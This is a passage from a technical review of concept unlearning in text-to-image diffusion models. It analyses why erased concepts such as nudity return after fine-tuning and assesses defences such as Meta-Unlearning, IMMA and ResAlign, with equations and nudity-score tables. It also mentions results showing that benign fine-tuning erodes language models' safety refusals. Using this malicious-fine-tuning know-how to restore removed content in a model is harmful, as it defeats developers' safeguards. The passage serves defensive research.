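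For a small step, the middle term dominates unless it is zero. The forget loss therefore rises when the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions, so that $g^\top u<0$. For example, if $g=(1,0)$ and $u=(-2,1)$, the inner product is $-2$, and a step of size 0.1 raises the forget loss by about 0.2.

Aladawi and colleagues give the condition with the opposite sign, $g^\top u>0$, and credit it to *The Illusion of Unlearning*. They describe a step that lowers the fine-tuning loss and raises the unlearning loss, but when the product is positive, a small fine-tuning step lowers both. Their sign would be correct for the ordinary denoising loss on pictures of the erased concept, which falls as the concept returns. The error does not affect their defence, which removes certain components of the gradient regardless of sign.

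Harmless data can satisfy the condition. Suppose unlearning stops where the forget and retain terms balance, so that $u=-\lambda\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$. If the user's data and loss resemble the developer's retain set, then $g\approx\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}=-u/\lambda$, and the first step raises the forget loss by about $\tau\|u\|^2/\lambda$, because fine-tuning follows the retain gradient without the forget term that had balanced it. This may be part of why Siddiqui and colleagues could restore forgotten pictures by training on the retain set alone, although the explanation does not apply if unlearning ends where both gradients are zero.

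Over a long run of small steps, the first-order terms have to add up to the total change in the forget loss. In that sense the condition always holds, and it remains to explain why the gradients conflict. A conflict can also develop during training, even if there is none at the start. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) analyse this for the safety training of language models in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*. For example, a model might have two weights, $a$ and $b$, with harm depending only on $b$, and a fine-tuning loss of $-a(1+b)$. At $(0,0)$ the gradient is $(-1,0)$, so the first step changes only $a$. But changing $a$ also changes the slope in $b$. With a step size of 0.1, $b$ is 0.01 after two steps, 0.03 after three and 0.06 after four. Springer and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, movement into sensitive directions early in training grows at least as fast as the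 square of training time, and harm at least as fast as the fourth power.

This may explain a result that otherwise seems to count against the gradient account. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) chose benign training examples for a language model according to how strongly their gradients conflicted with its safety training. Low-conflict, random and high-conflict examples all damaged safety to a similar degree, and Guo and colleagues conclude that conflict is sufficient for the damage but not necessary. The result is evidence against predicting the damage from conflict measured at the start of fine-tuning, but it doesn't rule out conflict that appears later. Alignment was a poor predictor in image classifiers too. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) found that the signed alignment between synthetic probe data and real pictures of a forgotten class did not track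 how strongly the class returned.

### The linear model

Suriyakumar and colleagues give the most explicit theory of revival in diffusion models. They shrink the network to a single matrix $W$, which takes a noisy picture $x_t$ and predicts its noise as $Wx_t$. The loss at noise level $t$ is

$$\mathcal{L}_t(W)=\mathbb{E}\,\|Wx_t-\epsilon\|^2,\qquad x_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,$$

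where $\alpha_t$ plays the part of the earlier $\bar\alpha_t$ and the clean fine-tuning pictures $x_0$ have covariance $\Sigma$. The erased concept is a subspace $\mathcal{C}$, a set of directions in the space of pictures, and the matrix $P_{\mathcal{C}}$ projects onto it. Unlearning counts as successful when $P_{\mathcal{C}}W=0$. A second subspace, $\mathcal{S}$, contains the directions that the gradients of the individual fine-tuning examples span, and $P_{\mathcal{S}}$ projects onto that. The overlap between the two is

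$$\gamma=\lambda_{\min}(P_{\mathcal{S}}P_{\mathcal{C}}P_{\mathcal{S}}),$$

the smallest eigenvalue of the product. Suriyakumar and colleagues then state two lower bounds:

$$\|P_{\mathcal{C}}\nabla_W\mathcal{L}_t\|_F\ \ge\ 2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\sqrt{\gamma},\qquad
\|P_{\mathcal{C}}\Delta W\|_F\ \ge\ \frac{2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\sqrt{\gamma}}{\alpha_t\lambda^{\mathcal{C}}_{\max}+(1-\alpha_t)} .$$

The Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ measures the size of a matrix. The first bound applies to the part of the fine-tuning gradient that lies in the erased subspace, and the second to $\Delta W$, the resulting change in the weights. The term $\lambda^{\mathcal{C}}_{\max}$ is the largest variance of the fine-tuning pictures within $\mathcal{C}$. If the pictures vary little within $\mathcal{C}$, the loss is shallow in those directions and even a small gradient can produce a large change. Suriyakumar and colleagues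 conclude that some resurgence is inevitable whenever the two subspaces overlap at all.

The model is simple enough to compute the gradient exactly. The noise is independent of the clean picture, so $\mathbb{E}[\epsilon x_t^\top]=\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,I$ and

$$\nabla_W\mathcal{L}_t=2\big(W\Sigma_t-\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,I\big),\qquad \Sigma_t=\alpha_t\Sigma+(1-\alpha_t)I .$$

Projecting onto $\mathcal{C}$ with $P_{\mathcal{C}}W=0$ leaves

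$$P_{\mathcal{C}}\nabla_W\mathcal{L}_t=-2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,P_{\mathcal{C}} .$$

The gradient in the erased subspace does not depend on the fine-tuning data, because it comes entirely from the noise that training adds. It would be the same for pictures of the erased concept, pictures of roses and blank pictures.

The first step therefore doesn't depend on the overlap, and $\gamma$ is zero anyway. The product $P_{\mathcal{S}}P_{\mathcal{C}}P_{\mathcal{S}}$ sends every direction outside $\mathcal{S}$ to zero, so its smallest eigenvalue is zero unless $\mathcal{S}$ is the whole space. If $\mathcal{S}$ is the whole space, the product is $P_{\mathcal{C}}$, whose smallest eigenvalue is zero unless the erased concept also fills the whole space. In every realistic case, both bounds guarantee only that a size is at least zero. Counting only the eigenvalues for directions inside $\mathcal{S}$ wouldn't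 fix this, because the added noise normally makes the example gradients span every direction.

The proposition also states the second bound without restricting the step size, but the proof covers only a gradient step of the best possible size, and a lower learning rate would change the weights less. The bound printed in the main text is also twice as large as the proof supports, because it omits a factor of two.

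### A two-dimensional example

Suppose a picture has only two numbers, the first for ordinary content and the second for the erased concept. Let both have variance 1 in the original training data, and take $\alpha_t=0.64$, so that $\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}=0.6$. The best original matrix is then $W=\text{diag}(0.6,\,0.6)$, and erasure in the sense of the linear model changes it to $\text{diag}(0.6,\,0)$. Three fine-tuning datasets, which differ only in how much they vary in the erased direction, give these results for the second weight:

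| Variance in the erased direction | Gradient at the start | Weight when training converges |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no trace of the concept) | −1.2 | 1.67 |
| 1 (as in the original data) | −1.2 | 0.60 |
| 4 (much more of the concept) | −1.2 | 0.21 |

The starting gradient is the same in each case, with a size of 1.2, although the first bound guarantees only that the size is at least zero. The datasets have different effects later, but these give little support to a theory of revival, because data with no trace of the concept move the weight furthest, past its original value of 0.6.

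Subtracting the predicted noise and rescaling gives the model's estimate of the clean picture in the erased direction, $(1-0.6w)\,x_t/0.8$, where $w$ is the weight. The original weight of 0.6 gives $0.8\,x_t$. A weight of 1.67 gives zero, so the model treats everything in that direction as noise and removes it, as a model that had never seen the concept would. A weight of zero gives $1.25\,x_t$, which leaves all the noise in. Setting the weight to zero is therefore a poor model of erasure, and the movement away from zero is mostly the network relearning how to remove noise.

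A fairer starting point would be the weights of a model that had never seen the concept, $P_{\mathcal{C}}W=P_{\mathcal{C}}/\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}$. The projected gradient then becomes

$$P_{\mathcal{C}}\nabla_W\mathcal{L}_t=\frac{2\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}}\,P_{\mathcal{C}}\Sigma .$$

The fine-tuning data now matter, as Suriyakumar and colleagues intended. But the gradient is zero when the fine-tuning pictures do not vary in the erased directions, so unrelated pictures could never restore the concept. More generally, a linear model trained to convergence depends only on the new data, not on its earlier training. In this model, photographs of George Takei could not restore Jennifer Aniston's face, although fine-tuning on other celebrities did so in the real experiments. Suriyakumar and colleagues say that their analysis covers only the linear case and leave open whether it extends to nonlinear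 models.

### Knowledge that survives elsewhere in the network

A network with more than one layer can keep knowledge in one place while an edit blocks its use in another. Gao and colleagues found this kind of mismatch between the internal features and the final layer of unlearned classifiers. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) studied this in two-layer networks small enough to interpret. They trained the networks to recognise logical clauses, such as four particular inputs all being true, and treated each clause as a concept. The first layer's weights show which clauses the network has encoded.

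One study erased a clause from networks in three ways, then fine-tuned the networks only on the other clauses. The first method subtracted the change in weights that extra training on the clause produces. Within 60 epochs of fine-tuning, 83% of these networks again recognised at least 80% of the erased clause's examples. The second method, gradient ascent, trained the networks to do badly on the clause, and 46% of them recovered to the same level in that time. Both methods had left the direction of the clause's weights almost unchanged. The third method trained a new network to imitate the old one on data without the clause, and the clause never returned.

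This is close to the control that studies of image generators lack. None of the fine-tuning data contained the erased clause, and the clause came back only where its encoding had survived. A two-layer logic network is much simpler than Stable Diffusion, but the result at least shows that a mechanism the linear model can't represent is enough to produce revival.

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes a more general theory of surviving knowledge, in which unlearning can make a language model less likely to answer without changing the distribution it would draw on if it did. Further training can then make an answer more likely again. The theory applies to knowledge acquired through fine-tuning. Its assumptions fail for pre-training, when image generators usually learn the faces and styles that developers want to erase.

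### Curvature and Proposition 1

Li and colleagues offer a different explanation to account for the success of ResAlign, their defence that rehearses fine-tuning. Suppose fine-tuning moves the weights by $\xi=\sigma z$, where $\sigma$ is a small distance and $z$ is a random direction with mean zero, spread evenly over all $d$ weights, so that $\mathbb{E}[zz^\top]=I/d$. In the Taylor expansion of the harmfulness loss, the first-order term averages to zero and the second-order term gives

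$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}(\theta+\xi)-\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}(\theta)\big]\approx\frac{\sigma^2}{2d}\,\text{Tr}\big(\nabla^2\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}(\theta)\big).$$

The trace of the Hessian is the sum of its eigenvalues, which are the curvatures along its principal directions. Li and colleagues conclude in Proposition 1 that minimising the expected rise in harm after fine-tuning is approximately the same as minimising this trace. They infer that ordinary unlearning may leave a model in a sharp valley, where any small change to its parameters greatly increases harm, while ResAlign finds a flatter one.

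A small trace doesn't guarantee flatness, though. A harmfulness loss of $50a^2-50b^2$ has curvatures of 100 and −100 and a trace of zero, but moving $a$ from 0 to 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5. Minimising the trace can even favour large negative curvatures. Li and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that steep directions can cancel. They expect that simulating varied attacks will keep harm low at least along the simulated directions, which is reasonable but not proved by Proposition 1.

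Springer and colleagues derive nearly the same formula for a random update, with the same division by the number of weights, and use it as a null model that real fine-tuning contradicts. In a model with 1,000 weights where harm curves in only one direction, with curvature 100, a random movement of length 0.1 raises harm by 0.0005 on average. A movement of the same length along the curved direction raises it by 0.5. In a model with many millions of weights, random drift should be almost harmless if only a few directions are sensitive. Benign fine-tuning does far more damage than this, which suggests that its direction isn't random.

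The analysis assumes that fine-tuning moves the weights evenly in all directions, with an average movement of zero. Li and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing out that ResAlign simulates fine-tuning with many datasets and settings. But a thousand simulated runs produce at most a thousand directions, far too few to spread evenly over millions of weights. The runs also all start from the same model and mostly reduce similar losses, so their average movement is unlikely to be zero. If it isn't zero, the first-order term returns, and so does the gradient condition. Li and colleagues describe the analysis as qualitative and say that it becomes less accurate when the weights move a long way.

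Kodama and colleagues tested whether the weights in their two-layer networks drift randomly during fine-tuning or reverse the changes made during erasure. For each clause, they compared the change in weights during fine-tuning with the change during erasure. On average, between 91% and 100% of the fine-tuning change lay along the line of the erasure change, whereas random drift would give about 42% for a clause of four inputs. The measure does not distinguish backward from forward movement along that line, but backward movement is more likely because most clauses returned. The figure was almost as high for clauses that were not targeted for erasure, so some of the alignment may come from the symmetry of the clauses. Random drift still looks like a poor description of these networks.

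Evidence on flatness is mixed. Guo and colleagues found that safety training made a language model's refusal behaviour about a hundred times less sharp in most layers, measured by the largest eigenvalue of a curvature matrix. Even so, fine-tuning on as few as 100 benign examples raised the share of harmful requests that models answered from nearly zero to as much as 85.7%. Sharpness in the final layer grew elevenfold during this fine-tuning, so a measurement at release would have missed the increase. The low initial sharpness may partly reflect how confidently the model refused, since a confident model has small gradients. The comparison is also between a safety-trained model and its predecessor without that training, so it does not show whether flatter unlearned models withstand fine-tuning for longer than sharper ones. In the same study, sharpness-aware training, which seeks flat regions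 directly, reduced the early damage, but the protection weakened with more data.

### What the image experiments favour

These accounts make different predictions about the user's data. If fine-tuning were a random step, the content of the pictures should matter only through how far they move the weights. In the linear model with zero weights, the first step should not depend on the pictures. Under the gradient condition, pictures similar to the removed content can do more damage because they can produce more strongly conflicting gradients. The experiments on near and distant training data fit the gradient condition better, but they are not conclusive, partly because datasets may also differ in how far they move the weights.

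The gradient condition also depends on which weights the user trains, because the inner product is a sum over individual weights and frozen weights contribute nothing to it. Aladawi and colleagues reason similarly about the two versions of ESD. After ESD-u, Van Gogh's style returned late in fine-tuning and golf balls returned after only 50 images. After ESD-x, the style did not return and golf balls took longer to return. They suggest that ordinary fine-tuning has a direct route to the weights that ESD-u edits, and that styles are harder to restore because they are spread over many layers. However, full fine-tuning also changes the cross-attention weights that ESD-x edits, and one style and one object are too few to establish a general rule about either.

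None of the accounts explains why erasing more concepts made revival worse for ESD but not for the other six methods. The claim that fine-tuning a large image generator reverses its erasure as directly as in the logic networks is also still a conjecture. Researchers could test it by fine-tuning an ESD model on near and distant data, recording $g^\top u$ at every step, and measuring how much of the movement runs back towards the original weights. As a control, they would need to move the weights equally far in random directions. If the concept stayed erased after these random moves but returned after benign training of the same length, curvature alone could not explain its return.

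## Meta-Unlearning: rehearsing one malicious fine-tuning run

Developers can simulate a fine-tuning attack without an agreed explanation of why removed content returns. Meta-Unlearning, which Gao and colleagues developed for image generators, simulates one kind of attack, further training on the removed content. It reverses a technique meant to make fine-tuning easier.

### From easy fine-tuning to difficult fine-tuning

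That technique is model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML). Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, looked for starting weights from which a model could learn a new task in a few steps from a few examples. For each practice task $i$, MAML takes a trial step and then changes the starting weights to reduce the loss *after* that step:

$$\theta_i'=\theta-\alpha\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_i(\theta),\qquad \min_\theta\sum_i\mathcal{L}_i(\theta_i').$$

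Since $\theta_i'$ contains a gradient, the outer update needs the gradient of a gradient. This requires an extra backward pass through the network, which some later methods skip.

In *Self-Destructing Models*, Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) reversed the outer objective for tasks a developer wants to block. Their algorithm adapts a copy of the model to the harmful task for several steps, then changes the original weights to make the adapted copy worse at it. A second term keeps the model good at a useful task. Ideally, an attacker would gain nothing by starting from the released model instead of from random weights.

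The experiment used BERT-tiny, a very small language model, and a set of professional biographies. The model had to stay good at identifying a person's profession but become hard to train to identify their gender. Pronouns in the biographies were replaced with "they", because otherwise even an untrained model could learn the gender task from ten examples. Attackers who could try 50 combinations of fine-tuning settings did about as well with the blocked model as with one that started from random weights. Without simulated fine-tuning, the method gave no visible protection, but 16 simulated steps were enough even against attackers who took up to 1,000. The experiment covered only one pair of tasks on a tiny model, and the developer needed data for the harmful task to block it.

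Zheng and Yeh (2023), in *IMMA*, brought the idea to text-to-image models. IMMA solves

$$\max_\theta\ \mathcal{L}_A(x_I',c';\theta,\phi^\star)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \phi^\star=\arg\min_\phi\ \mathcal{L}_A(x_A',c';\theta,\phi),$$

where $c'$ is the concept to block, $A$ is the fine-tuning method, $\phi$ stands for the weights that $A$ trains, and $x_A'$ and $x_I'$ are separate samples of pictures of the concept. The inner problem learns the concept as well as it can, and the outer problem makes the result as bad as possible. Solving the inner problem fully every time would cost too much, so IMMA takes one gradient step per round and carries the simulated attacker's progress over to the next round. The outer update changes only the cross-attention layers.

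IMMA can block a new subject, such as one particular purse, or make an erased one harder to relearn. Zheng and Yeh used ESD to erase ten kinds of object, one at a time, and then fine-tuned with LoRA on pictures of the erased object. Three epochs raised a classifier's average recognition of the object from 1.3% to 45.5% without IMMA, but only to 2.2% with it. IMMA also lowered recognition of the nine other objects from 70.6% to 49.3%, and from 63.8% to 25.5% in the model protected against garbage trucks. Some of the resistance may therefore come from the model drawing objects worse in general. IMMA had a weaker effect on nudity: after fine-tuning on unsafe images, the ESD model produced about 60% less detected nudity than the original Stable Diffusion without IMMA, and about 80% less with it.

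*Multi-concept Model Immunization through Differentiable Model Merging* (Zheng and Yeh, 2024) extended this to several concepts at once. Its method, MIMA, makes one copy of the model per concept, takes a simulated training step on each, and merges the copies. It averages most of the weights but combines the cross-attention key and value weights by solving a constrained least-squares problem similar to the one in UCE. The outer update then raises the merged model's loss on all the concepts, with gradients passing back through the merge. After UCE erased three objects, LoRA fine-tuning raised their average recognition to 39.0% without immunisation, but only to 1.42% with MIMA. An IMMA-style defence that pooled the concepts' training data left recognition at 15.6%. Recognition of other objects fell from 81.7% to 77.1% with MIMA, a smaller drop than with IMMA, though the two experiments used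 different erasure methods.

### The algorithm

IMMA and MIMA start from a model that may already have lost a concept and make the concept harder to learn. Meta-Unlearning can combine erasure and rehearsal in one training run. Each round has five steps:

1. The developer picks part of the forget set to serve as the attacker's data, $\mathcal{D}_{\text{FT}}$.
2. For erasure methods that use training, such as ESD and SDD, the developer computes the ordinary unlearning gradient and multiplies it by a weight $\gamma_1$.
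3. A copy of the current weights $\theta$ goes through $M$ steps of fine-tuning on $\mathcal{D}_{\text{FT}}$ and ends at $\theta^{\text{FT}}$.
4. The developer evaluates a meta objective at $\theta^{\text{FT}}$ and computes its gradient with respect to the weights *before* fine-tuning. This hypergradient gets a weight of $\gamma_2$.
5. The sum of the two gradients updates $\theta$, and the developer discards the fine-tuned copy.

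UCE and RECE edit the weights by formula, so they have no unlearning gradient to add. The developer applies the edit and then runs the loop with the meta objective alone. Gao and colleagues trained the ESD versions for 1,000 rounds and the SDD version for 1,500. According to Aladawi and colleagues, Meta-Unlearning takes about two hours and more than 40 GB of graphics memory.

The meta objective, which the outer loop minimises, is

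$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{meta}}=-\mathcal{L}_{\text{DM}}(\theta^{\text{FT}};\mathcal{D}_{\text{FT}})-\zeta\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{DM}}(\theta^{\text{FT}};\mathcal{D}_{\text{retain}})-\mathcal{L}_{\text{DM}}(\theta;\mathcal{D}_{\text{retain}})\big].$$

The first part falls when the fine-tuned copy is still bad at generating the removed content. The bracket measures how much the simulated attack damaged the copy's performance on the retain set, and because it is subtracted, more damage lowers the loss. Gao and colleagues call this self-destruction. For example, if someone trains the model to produce nudity, it should also lose related harmless knowledge, such as how to draw skin. Henderson and colleagues' models were "self-destructing" in a milder sense, since their training protected performance on the useful task.

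### The two working terms

A first-order expansion shows what the objective does to the weights. Write $F$ for the diffusion loss on $\mathcal{D}_{\text{FT}}$ and $R$ for the loss on the retain set, with gradients $g_F$ and $g_R$ at $\theta$. Unlike the forget loss in the earlier analysis of revival, $F$ is *low* when the model can generate the removed content. One simulated step gives $\theta^{\text{FT}}=\theta-\tau g_F$, so

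$$F(\theta^{\text{FT}})\approx F(\theta)-\tau\|g_F\|^2,\qquad R(\theta^{\text{FT}})\approx R(\theta)-\tau\,g_F^\top g_R .$$

Substituting both into the meta objective leaves

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{meta}}\approx -F(\theta)+\tau\|g_F\|^2+\tau\zeta\,g_F^\top g_R .$$

The term $-F$ is ordinary unlearning, which makes the model worse at the removed content before any attack. The other two terms come from the rehearsal. Minimising $\|g_F\|^2$ shrinks the gradient an attacker would follow, which slows relearning. Minimising $g_F^\top g_R$ pushes the forget and retain gradients towards opposite directions, so that a step that relearns the removed content also makes the model worse at the retained content.

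Suppose the loss on the removed content has gradient $g_F=(1,0)$ and the retain loss has gradient $g_R=(-0.5,1)$. An attacker who takes a gradient step of size 0.1 on the removed content moves the weights by $(-0.1,0)$. The loss on that content falls by about 0.1, while the retain loss rises by about $(-0.5)\times(-0.1)=0.05$. If $g_R$ were $(0.5,1)$, the same step would lower both losses, with the retain loss falling by about 0.05. Because the inner product is symmetric, a small gradient step on the retain data in the first case would also raise the loss on the removed content. This might help the model withstand some benign fine-tuning.

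The conflict hurts only an attacker who trains on the removed content alone. If the data contain pictures of removed and retained content with equal weight, the combined gradient is $(0.5,1)$, and a step of 0.1 lowers the forget loss by 0.05 and the retain loss by 0.075. Gao and colleagues did not test mixed data.

*On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (2018) derives a term with the opposite effect to the second working term. Ordinary meta-learning increases the inner product between gradients from different batches of the same task, so that training on one batch also helps with the other. Meta-Unlearning instead decreases the inner product between the gradients for two kinds of content that a model would normally learn together.

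There is some disagreement over how Meta-Unlearning computes its hypergradient. Li and colleagues, who compare it with their own defence, ResAlign, describe it as using a shortcut that ignores how the simulated step depends on the starting weights. Gao and colleagues describe back-propagating through the step. The difference matters less than it may seem. With $H_F$ and $H_R$ for the second-derivative matrices of the two losses, the full gradient and the shortcut are, to first order in $\tau$,

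$$-g_F+2\tau H_Fg_F+\tau\zeta(H_Fg_R+H_Rg_F)\qquad\text{and}\qquad -g_F+\tau H_Fg_F+\tau\zeta H_Rg_F .$$

The shortcut keeps half of the term that shrinks the forget gradient and one of the two parts that make the gradients oppose each other. It would weaken both effects without removing either.

*Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025) offers a different explanation for why rehearsal helps, based on work with language models. It suggests that ordinary unlearning makes harmful circuits dormant, so gradients no longer locate them. Fine-tuning a copy on the forget set reactivates these circuits, which lets the defence target them. This would fit the finding of Kodama and colleagues that erased clauses in logic networks came back only where their encoding had survived. The explanation is still a hypothesis, and a single small step may not reactivate much in an image generator.

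### Why a small gradient mainly buys time

Raising $F$ while shrinking its gradient tends to move the model towards a local maximum of the loss, where the gradient is close to zero. An attacker starting there makes slow progress at first, then speeds up as the gradient grows. Suppose $F=-w^2/2$, so that each gradient descent step of size 0.1 multiplies the weight $w$ by 1.1. Reaching $w=1$ takes 25 steps from $w=0.1$ and 49 steps from $w=0.01$, so making the starting gradient ten times smaller only about doubles the length of the attack.

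Common optimisers such as Adam can reduce the benefit further. Adam divides each weight's gradient by its recent typical size, so uniformly small gradients still produce steps of nearly normal size. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) reports a similar problem for a different defence, which aims to slow relearning. When the attacker used Adam on Stable Diffusion, that defence did about as well as existing unlearning methods, and the relearned models' pictures closely resembled the original's.

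Gao and colleagues found that the choice of optimiser made little difference to Meta-Unlearning. With the version built on ESD-u-3, nudity scores after malicious fine-tuning were 26.76% for plain gradient descent, 25.35% for Adam and 26.06% for gradient descent with momentum. Gao and colleagues don't specify whether they changed the optimiser in the rehearsal or in the attack. If they changed it in the attack, the protection probably doesn't depend much on small gradients.

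### Results after harmful fine-tuning

The main tests used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and six base methods: SDD, UCE, RECE, ESD-u at erasure strengths 1 and 3, and ESD-f, which edits the whole U-Net, at strength 3. Stable Diffusion generated the pictures for the rehearsal. For the attacks, Gao and colleagues used a different model, FLUX.1, to generate pictures from either one harmful prompt or several. The attacks therefore did not exactly repeat the rehearsal, though both used generated pictures of the same subject.

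The table gives nudity scores in percent, without and then with Meta-Unlearning. The unedited model scored 97.18%.

| Base method | Before fine-tuning | Several prompts, 50 steps | Several prompts, 300 steps | One prompt, 50 steps | One prompt, 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u-1 | 6.34 / 0.00 | 19.01 / 8.45 | 34.51 / 26.06 | 23.24 / 4.23 | 53.52 / 38.03 |
| ESD-u-3 | 3.52 / 0.00 | 26.76 / 3.52 | 33.80 / 26.76 | 23.24 / 8.45 | 35.92 / 26.06 |
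| ESD-f-3 | 6.34 / 0.00 | 32.39 / 2.11 | 55.63 / 33.10 | 47.89 / 5.63 | 59.86 / 35.92 |
| SDD | 1.41 / 0.00 | 33.10 / 20.42 | 54.23 / 48.59 | 42.96 / 15.49 | 53.52 / 35.21 |
| UCE | 16.90 / 1.41 | 36.62 / 24.65 | 36.62 / 25.35 | 28.17 / 18.31 | 57.75 / 42.96 |
| RECE | 4.93 / 4.23 | 16.20 / 7.04 | 22.54 / 13.38 | 11.27 / 5.63 | 22.54 / 15.49 |

Meta-Unlearning lowered the score in every comparison, including those at 100 and 200 steps, with the largest reductions early in fine-tuning. On the multi-prompt set, the average score over the six methods after 50 steps was 27.3% without the defence and 11.0% with it, a relative reduction of 60%. After 300 steps, the averages were 39.6% and 28.9%, a relative reduction of 27%.

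Differences between individual scores are less certain than the two decimal places suggest. All the scores are whole multiples of 1/142, which probably means one picture for each of 142 prompts. If so, the scores for ESD-u-1 after 300 steps on the multi-prompt set, 34.51% and 26.06%, are 49 and 37 pictures. The SDD scores, 54.23% and 48.59%, differ by eight pictures, which could be due to chance. The consistency across methods and datasets is stronger evidence than any single score.

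Other detectors gave similar results for ESD-f-3. After 50 steps on the multi-prompt set, Stable Diffusion's own safety checker flagged 39.44% of images from the undefended model and 8.45% of those from the defended one. After 300 steps, the figures were 57.75% and 43.66%.

The defence had little effect on ordinary image quality before fine-tuning. On 10,000 captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, it worsened FID for four methods and improved it for two. FID worsened most with UCE, from 17.59 to 19.20, and improved most with ESD-f-3, from 21.38 to 18.54. CLIP scores fell by at most 0.47 and rose by 1.34 for SDD. These results are much more encouraging than those for IMMA, which damaged other objects, although FID and CLIP scores could fail to reflect the loss of a few specific subjects.

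The evidence for the larger model, SDXL, consists of example pictures. In these, the undefended ESD-u-1 and UCE versions produced nudity again after 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning, while the defended versions did not. Gao and colleagues show the same contrast for SpongeBob, Snoopy and the styles of Thomas Kinkade and Kelly McKernan, all with ESD-u-1. A few examples can't show how often the defence fails. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the defended ESD-u-1 model scored 13.38% on the multi-prompt set after 100 steps, so most of its pictures would also have looked like successes.

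### Prevention or delay

The scores mostly show that Meta-Unlearning delays relearning, although the paper's subtitle describes it as "preventing relearning". With ESD-u-1, 300 steps on the multi-prompt set restored about as much nudity in the defended model as 150 steps would have in the undefended one. With SDD, the undefended model needed fewer than 100 steps to reach the level that the defended model reached after 300. The defence held up best with UCE and RECE, where the defended models after 300 steps still produced less nudity than the undefended ones after 50. Even so, the defended scores rose over those 300 steps from 1.41% to 25.35% for UCE and from 4.23% to 13.38% for RECE.

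Some of the benefit also comes from better erasure at the start, as expected from the $-F$ term. Over 300 steps, the score for ESD-u-1 rose almost as much with the defence (26.06 points) as without it (28.17 points). UCE's score rose more with the defence, by 23.94 points instead of 19.72, and stayed lower only because it began at 1.41% instead of 16.90%. ESD-f-3 and RECE are better evidence that rehearsal itself helps, since the defence reduced the rise in their scores by about a third for ESD-f-3 and about half for RECE. For ESD-u-1 and UCE, an undefended model with equally thorough erasure would have been a fairer comparison.

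The results do not rule out a more lasting effect. On the multi-prompt set, the scores of four defended models stopped rising between 200 and 300 steps, at levels well below those of the undefended models. On the single-prompt set, all six defended scores were still rising when the test ended. Longer runs would show whether the defended and undefended scores eventually meet. Suriyakumar and colleagues used 1,000 steps in their tests of benign fine-tuning, so 300 steps is not an especially long attack.

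Simulating a longer attack did not help, which is surprising. Gao and colleagues varied the number of inner steps $M$ with ESD-u-3:

| Simulated steps $M$ | Nudity score after attack | FID before attack | CLIP score before attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.76% | 20.52 | 29.65 |
| 3 | 28.17% | 19.72 | 30.36 |
| 5 | 32.39% | 17.92 | 30.98 |

Rehearsing more fine-tuning steps gave better pictures but less resistance. The first-order analysis predicts otherwise, since it treats $M$ steps as one step of size $M\tau$, which should strengthen both working terms. Henderson and colleagues had also found that their blocking depended on an inner loop of several steps. The results may differ because gradients become noisier as they pass back through more steps of a diffusion model. The figures may also be wrong, because the FID and CLIP score for $M=1$ are identical to those of the undefended ESD-u-3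 model in the main results, where the defended model scored 19.98 and 29.86.

The balance between $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ mattered mainly when training was short. After 300 rounds with ESD-u-1, giving the meta objective ten times the weight of ordinary unlearning produced a nudity score of 12.68% before the attack and 22.54% after it. Reversing the weights gave 8.45% before and 28.17% after. After 1,000 rounds, the weighting made almost no difference.

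### How far the model self-destructed

A model could resist relearning without losing any harmless ability, so self-destruction needs separate evidence. Gao and colleagues tracked $g_F^\top g_R$ over 100 rounds of Meta-Unlearning with UCE, training only the first cross-attention layer and scaling the gradients to the same length. The values were noisy, but a fitted line sloped downwards, which means the two gradients became less aligned. For an attack to damage retained knowledge in the way the theory describes, the product must also fall below zero.

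They then looked for the damage directly, using "woman" as a harmless concept related to nudity. They fine-tuned the defended UCE model on the single-prompt harmful set for 1 to 12 steps and generated pictures for "woman" along the way. After one step, the picture had no human features. With further training, the model drew women again, and the pictures improved but stayed fairly low in quality.

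The damage to the pictures was greatest at the start of the attack, which then repaired some of it, whereas self-destruction is designed to make the pictures worse as the attack goes on. One likely reason is that the harmful training pictures showed women, so teaching the model nudity also taught it to draw women again. Self-destruction may last longer for related subjects that the attacker's pictures don't show, but Gao and colleagues did not test this.

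The test also lacks a comparison with an undefended model under the same fine-tuning, and testing one word isn't enough to establish a general effect. The reported FID and CLIP scores were all measured before fine-tuning, so they can't show whether harmful training degraded ordinary pictures. Measuring the retain loss before and after each attack would have tested the second working term directly. The lower nudity scores are evidence of slower relearning, but without that measurement they don't establish that self-destruction caused it.

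## ResAlign: rehearsing many kinds of fine-tuning

Meta-Unlearning prepares a model only for fine-tuning on harmful pictures with a fixed training procedure. Most people who fine-tune an image generator use harmless pictures and choose their own learning rate, optimiser and number of steps. ResAlign, which Li and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2025, draws these settings at random during unlearning, so its protection depends less on a single guess about how the user will fine-tune the model. It also estimates the hypergradient differently from earlier defences.

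### The penalty on regained harm

ResAlign minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}(\theta)+\alpha R(\theta)+\beta\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}(\theta^{\text{FT}})-\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}(\theta)\big].$$

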